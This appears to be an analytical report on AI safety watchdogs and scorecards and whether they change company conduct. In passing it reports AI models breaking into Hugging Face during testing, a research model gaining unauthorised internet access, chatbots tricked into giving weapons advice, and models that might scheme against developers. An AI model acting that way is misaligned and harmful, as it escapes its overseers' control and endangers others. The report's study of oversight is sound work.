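In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to the Midas Project, Encode and several other non-profits that had criticised it. It issued them as part of its court case with Elon Musk, a co-founder who was trying to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional company.

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI wanted to know who funded his group. The company also demanded a record of everyone the group had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees. Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena that also asked for private messages about SB 53, a bill Encode supported and OpenAI opposed.

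Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that several groups had joined Musk in opposing the restructuring, and that this raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with him. Those questions were reasonable in some cases, since Encode had filed a brief in the lawsuit and the Future of Life Institute, which OpenAI also subpoenaed, had taken money from Musk years earlier. But Johnston and Calvin denied that Musk funded their groups, and a list of journalists went well beyond what OpenAI needed to find that out. The messages about SB 53 had even less to do with Musk's case.

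OpenAI's demands were a burden on its critics even if it didn't mean to intimidate them, and nobody has proved that it did. A non-profit with a handful of staff has to hire a lawyer and search its files. Johnston said that insurers then refused to cover the Midas Project, citing the dispute. Few small groups can safely publish accusations against a rich company without insurance. The Midas Project still kept going and made the first public allegation under SB 53 a few months later. It is harder to know whether other groups chose an easier target, or whether former employees stopped talking to watchdogs because OpenAI might get their names.

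### Testing the defences

Saved copies work best against quiet changes, but Anthropic recorded both of the following edits in its public change log. In May 2025, the month it first had to meet a stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the greater danger came from large numbers of outside users. In July 2026 it changed who it promised would see completely unredacted Risk Reports, from all staff with ordinary security clearance to at least 200 employees. It had previously cited its many internal readers as a check on excessive redaction.

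Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for several small updates but not for its biggest change, the February 2026 rewrite, which the change log covers in two sentences and a link. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would probably be unreadable, so the watchdog needs its own table showing what happened to each promise. Even a perfect table would not have stopped the change, which Anthropic made openly and defended.

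A watchdog has to score open retreats if it is to discourage them. It could, for example, keep a withdrawn promise on the scorecard for two years, marked "withdrawn", so that deleting it brings no immediate benefit. Karnofsky reasonably objects to penalising every revision. He wants people to judge each change on its merits instead of presuming it is bad, and says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected people to treat revisions as dishonourable. Too harsh a penalty would therefore once again reward institutions for staying silent instead of making promises.

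The penalty could depend on how the institution retreats from its commitment. A company that gives notice, explains the change and offers something checkable in return should be penalized less than one that just deletes the page containing the commitment. By that test, Anthropic did well on explanation but less well on what it offered, since its roadmap goals aren't binding and outsiders can't verify all of them. The watchdog should publish this judgement beside the overall grade, because the grade alone can hide it.

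A watchdog can best protect its ratings against withdrawal by using only public documents. A college can't leave FIRE's list by refusing to answer its letters or by hiding its rules behind a password. The Human Rights Campaign has sometimes used public information to score companies that didn't reply, but it can't learn the details of a private health plan from that information. For such questions, it could show the company's last confirmed answer with its date, and drop it after a year or two. Readers would then see that the evidence was getting old, and the company couldn't erase a poor answer by withdrawing.

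Diverse funding makes it harder to close a watchdog by frightening a few major donors. Ranking Digital Rights has described how funding cuts leave such groups open to corporate pressure. The Human Rights Campaign takes sponsorship from large companies, including some it rates, so a company that leaves its index can also withdraw a donation. But having many donors would not have spared the Midas Project a subpoena. Publishing its donors in advance might have answered OpenAI's stated question at little expense, but it would have risked exposing those donors to similar demands. A shared legal fund or insurance pool for small watchdogs would more directly address the costs Johnston described, though nobody has shown that one would work.

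Anthropic said it retreated because a careful company loses ground to careless ones. None of these defences removes that reason, but a pledge that binds all competitors at once would. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that the companies would act only if rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under identical terms that everyone could verify. The companies haven't defined what would start or end such a pause, or who would decide.

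Karnofsky doubts that better coordination would be enough, because he thinks some companies would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a voluntary pledge will fail as soon as one capable company refuses to sign, and only a law could bind that company. Amodei now wants a law that would require independent testing, place outside evaluators inside AI companies and limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Such a law could bind every company that operates in the United States, but not a Chinese developer that stays out of the country.

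Watchdogs could still make conditional pledges harder to evade. Anthropic has promised to delay its most capable models if all its close rivals have strong protections that it can't match, but Anthropic itself decides whether that has happened. A watchdog could publish its own assessment of each rival twice a year and ask Anthropic to explain any disagreement. For now, the watchdog could easily conclude that the condition hasn't been met, since the AI Safety Index gives no company a grade above C+.

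## What AI company scorecards have changed so far

Scorecards have got AI companies to answer questions they had not answered in public before. This change in disclosure is the best documented so far. When companies change how they test or release models, a scandal or a new law could usually explain the change instead.

### Companies that filled in a report

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which companies build other products. The index's 100 indicators cover matters such as where training data came from and how a company enforces its rules for users.

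For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers scored ten companies on what they had already published. The scores ranged from 12 to 54, and the team hoped they would motivate the companies to improve, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. For the second edition, the team kept the same indicators but asked each company to submit a report covering all of them.

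| Edition | Companies asked for a report | Reports submitted | Companies scored | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | None | None | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 19 | 14 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 23 | 7 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in their 2024 reports. If each of those indicators earned a point, the average score without the new information would have been about 41, not far above the 2023 figure. Most of the rise therefore seems to have come from asking companies for information.

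Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main model. Others explained how they enforced their usage policies. Some of the new information was less revealing, such as clarifications that companies had not used human labour to create training data.

These disclosures are easy to attribute to the index because the companies wrote the reports for it, within months of the request, and answered its questions one by one. The European Union was finishing its AI Act at the time, which may have made the companies more willing to cooperate, but the Act didn't require them to fill in this questionnaire.

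After the earlier gains, the average score fell 17 points in 2025, although much of the drop could be due to a harder test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and the team derived the other 36 from old ones. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing its model's abilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for.

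Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, and still came third. A harder test also doesn't easily explain why Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29 when Amazon lost only 2. Mistral had stopped submitting a report, but Anthropic had too, and it lost 5 points.

Participation fell from 74% of the companies contacted to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell mainly to businesses, which is a weak excuse because the three highest scorers also sell mainly to businesses. The researchers compiled reports themselves for six companies that had not sent one, including Anthropic and xAI. Ten others,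 including Apple and Microsoft, avoided a score by not taking part.

Companies still responded when the researchers showed them their provisional results. They clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by nearly ten points. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, a company will stop disclosing more once its rank is no longer very low.

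### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published its first AI Safety Index in December 2024. It had 42 indicators and gave Meta an F, as Tom's Guide reported in *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. A year later, few grades in the third edition were above a C, according to Kulp (2025) in *It's 'kind of jarring'*. In the fourth edition, in summer 2026, 10 of the 54 domain grades were above a C.

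The last two editions are the easiest to compare, because the institute kept all 35 indicators from winter 2025 and added two. Of the eight companies in both, only Meta improved its overall grade, from a D to a D+. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud kept the same grade, and OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got lower ones.

OpenAI's fall from a C+ to a C may mean almost nothing, since its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the boundary. DeepSeek's fall from a D to an F is more substantial, at least half a point if the institute rounded grades down in both editions. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, can't explain this alone. They affect only one of six domains, so DeepSeek would have needed nearly an A in that domain in 2025 for them to cause the whole drop. The reviewers may have become stricter, or DeepSeek may have failed to keep up with rising expectations.

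Meta's improved grade is the best candidate for an effect of the scorecards, but it has several possible causes. The Future of Life Institute praises Meta's safety framework for giving more detail on how the company identifies risks. It also notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Meta had also started answering the institute's survey, which earns credit directly and gives reviewers more evidence.

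Five companies answered that survey for the first time in winter 2025, according to the institute's own announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). Five also answered in 2026, though xAI had dropped out and Meta had joined. The share of companies answering fell from 63% to 56% because the institute had added Mistral to the list.

The five companies that answered the questions in 2026 also took the top five places. Answering probably helped their scores a little, but companies that take safety more seriously may also be more willing to answer. As with the Stanford reports, the answers are the easiest effect to attribute to the scorecard. Sixteen of the questions concern whistleblowing and three concern models that only a company's staff use, subjects on which companies otherwise publish little.

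Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He said companies had shown little or no interest in the early editions, and he took the growth in participation since then as a sign that "they care". He may be right, because somebody at each company has to collect the answers, and an unanswered question can prompt a discussion. But he named no company or decision, and he has an obvious interest in making the claim. Ranking Digital Rights had an outside evaluator interview company staff about its influence. The institute could do the same with the people who filled in its survey.

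### OpenAI's whistleblowing policy

OpenAI was the first of the large AI companies to publish its full whistleblowing policy, and the Index now rewards companies for doing this. But it published the policy in autumn 2024, before the first Index came out, so its grade cannot have been the reason.

Public embarrassment is a much better explanation. In May 2024 the press reported that people leaving OpenAI could lose their shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. The following month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for protection for employees who raise concerns about risks.

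AIWI, the group that supports AI whistleblowers, has since campaigned for other companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The Future of Life Institute makes a similar request of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. If one of them agrees, it will be hard to tell which group persuaded it. A published policy may also do little for staff. Reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stopped somebody from criticising the company.

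### How companies respond to outside tests

Scorecards grade a company's general conduct, but some outsiders test its models and report particular dangers. One might expect companies to respond more readily to these reports, because a specific flaw is easier to fix than a D+. In November 2026 Stephen Casper and three colleagues published the largest study of whether they do, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*

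The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, universities and other evaluators, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings. The researchers kept 211 that were unfavourable, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's test for significant risk.

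They found no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. A response counted only if the company took a definite step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or limiting access, announced it, and explicitly connected it with the finding.

Suppose a government institute shows that users can trick a chatbot into giving advice on weapons, and the company adds a filter. The study counts this as a response only if the company publicly credits the institute. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, since announcing the fix means admitting the flaw and may help people find similar ones. The 14% is therefore a minimum for how often companies acted, and the true figure could be much higher.

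The 25 cases that remain under the strict rule are fairly convincing, because the company itself named the cause. The rule also shows how little the public can verify. Governments responded visibly to 40 of the 211 findings, but took binding action in only one of those cases.

The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the repairs, like those in industries such as drugs and energy. A scorecard could adopt part of this without any new law by listing each recommendation from the previous edition, the company's reply, and whether anyone outside the company had confirmed the change.

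### OpenAI's review before staff use

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before its staff used it widely. By November OpenAI required one review before a model could move from research to staff use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). An impact report could present this as a recommendation that the company adopted within four months.

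The scorecard may have led OpenAI to tighten its rules, since the timing and content both fit, but several other events each gave it a much stronger reason. In July, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, after which it paused a large training run and came under investigation in California. In September, it paused again after a research model gained limited internet access.

Other rules in the same document closely match the incidents. OpenAI's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The institute's main recommendations to OpenAI included neither measure.

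The review before staff use is a less obvious response to the breach. The models broke into Hugging Face during testing, so a check before staff used them would have come too late to prevent it. This is slight evidence that the idea came from an outside critic, though a company that has just had a serious accident may review all its procedures.

That critic may not have been the institute. In February the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without adequate safeguards on staff use, and OpenAI had admitted that it checked this use only afterwards. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they handle the risks of internal use. Google DeepMind had added internal use to its framework before the summer Index, which suggests the whole industry was moving in this direction.

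Internal records could separate these explanations.

| What an investigator might find | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A draft of the review rule from before July | The dispute in February or the new law came first |
| A memo proposing the rule and citing the Index | The institute contributed |
| A report on the Hugging Face breach that lists the rule among its remedies | The breach was the main cause |
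| Similar new rules in the same months at companies that had no breach and no such recommendation | Law or a wider trend was the main cause |

Outsiders can test the institute's influence by checking whether OpenAI grants its other requests. The institute also asked OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's Safety Advisory Group, to make its danger thresholds measurable and to bring its lobbying into line with its safety commitments. The breach gave OpenAI less reason to limit its leaders' power, so doing so would be better evidence of the institute's influence. The lobbying request is a less useful test, because OpenAI asked California for stricter rules only after the breach.

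Based on the current evidence, the breach probably explains most of the change. The institute may have helped by giving staff a ready-made proposal, but someone inside OpenAI would have to confirm that. California's lawsuit could make some of the records public.

### AI Lab Watch and SaferAI

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone and without funding. He had hoped to attract attention, but realised a few weeks before the 2024 launch that he wasn't on track to. He launched it anyway, mainly to get feedback on whether to continue. He told readers that the site would still have little public attention even if it got a thousand times more. He expected a better-placed organisation to produce a more popular scorecard soon, and the first AI Safety Index appeared that December.

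Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard in 2025. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he described it as mostly a collection of information and wrote, "I don’t feel great about the numbers", though he thought they were still much better than nothing. A reader asked what a score of 100%, or 37%, meant. The scores were very low, with no company getting more than 8% for preparing for models that might scheme against their developers, or more than 5% for protecting its model weights from the most capable spies.

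Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, though he said he might return or hand it to someone else. Its scores are not known to have changed any policy. Its more visible contribution was the post showing that xAI had broken its own limit on dishonesty. The Information then reported the violation, so even a site with few readers can matter if a journalist reads it.

Keeping such a site current takes a lot of work. The 2025 transparency index took its team a year, partly because the researchers had to search for information on companies that would not supply it. They tried an AI agent on six of these companies. On average, it found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed what the researchers had found on 8. People still had to check its results because some were irrelevant. An agent like this could make it easier for one person to maintain a scorecard,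 though it can't find anything a company hasn't published.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has a narrower scorecard that rates how companies manage risk. The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators to judge safety frameworks under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A company that improves its framework is therefore likely to score higher on both scorecards, so a rise in one isn't independent confirmation of a rise in the other.

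SaferAI lowered Anthropic's rating in October 2024, after the company rewrote its policy and made some of its thresholds less precise. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still asking Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Nearly two years of criticism seem to have had little effect on this point. Anthropic may disagree with the criticism, since nobody yet has a reliable numerical test for some of the dangers.

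### Compared with the older watchdogs

| | FIRE's speech code ratings | Ranking Digital Rights | Foundation Model Transparency Index | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edition | 2006 | 2015 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Institutions in recent editions | 493 | At least 25 | 13 | 9 |
| Cost of complying | Mostly staff time | Mostly staff time, sometimes conflict with a government | Staff time and possibly trade secrets | From staff time to delaying a model |
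| Legal backing | First Amendment, for public colleges | Privacy and reporting laws, for some indicators | EU law, for some indicators | State and EU laws on safety frameworks |
| Typical request | Change a named clause | Disclose a named practice | Answer a defined question | Anything from a named rule to a change of attitude |

The AI scorecards are new, so the lack of larger results is only weak evidence against them. Etisalat and Ooredoo were scored in several editions before they published even a privacy policy, and the share of schools that FIRE gave a red light rose in the second year of its ratings. But AI companies release new models every few months, so if they take ten years to respond, as Dartmouth did, they will have released many generations of models in the meantime.

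The small number of companies also makes any effect harder to detect. A single AI company that changes its position on safety can shift the average for all nine, while a new president at one college on FIRE's list hardly affects the overall trend.

The AI scorecards have had more success with disclosure than with conduct, perhaps because disclosure is easier for companies. Filling in a report takes staff a few weeks, whereas holding back a model could make a company lose its lead. But even requests for disclosure have had mixed results, since half as many companies sent Stanford a report in 2025 as in 2024.

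The scorecards' requests to companies could be clearer. Each indicator in the transparency index includes an example of an answer that would earn the point. The Future of Life Institute gives some companies equally specific advice, such as taking away the power to override a safety committee. But it also tells Anthropic to "treat prevention as seriously as interpretability/detection", which no outsider could confirm it had done. It gave Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek word-for-word the same recommendations. FIRE's staff would have sent each company the clause to change and a draft replacement.

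Legal backing is changing faster than the other points of comparison. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's law by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Most outside evaluators have so far worked without access to companies' live internal systems. Auditors who get that access could check conduct that scorecard writers can only ask companies about. The law will also make the scorecards' influence harder to measure, because a company that publishes a better framework next year may be responding to the audit requirement rather than to its score.
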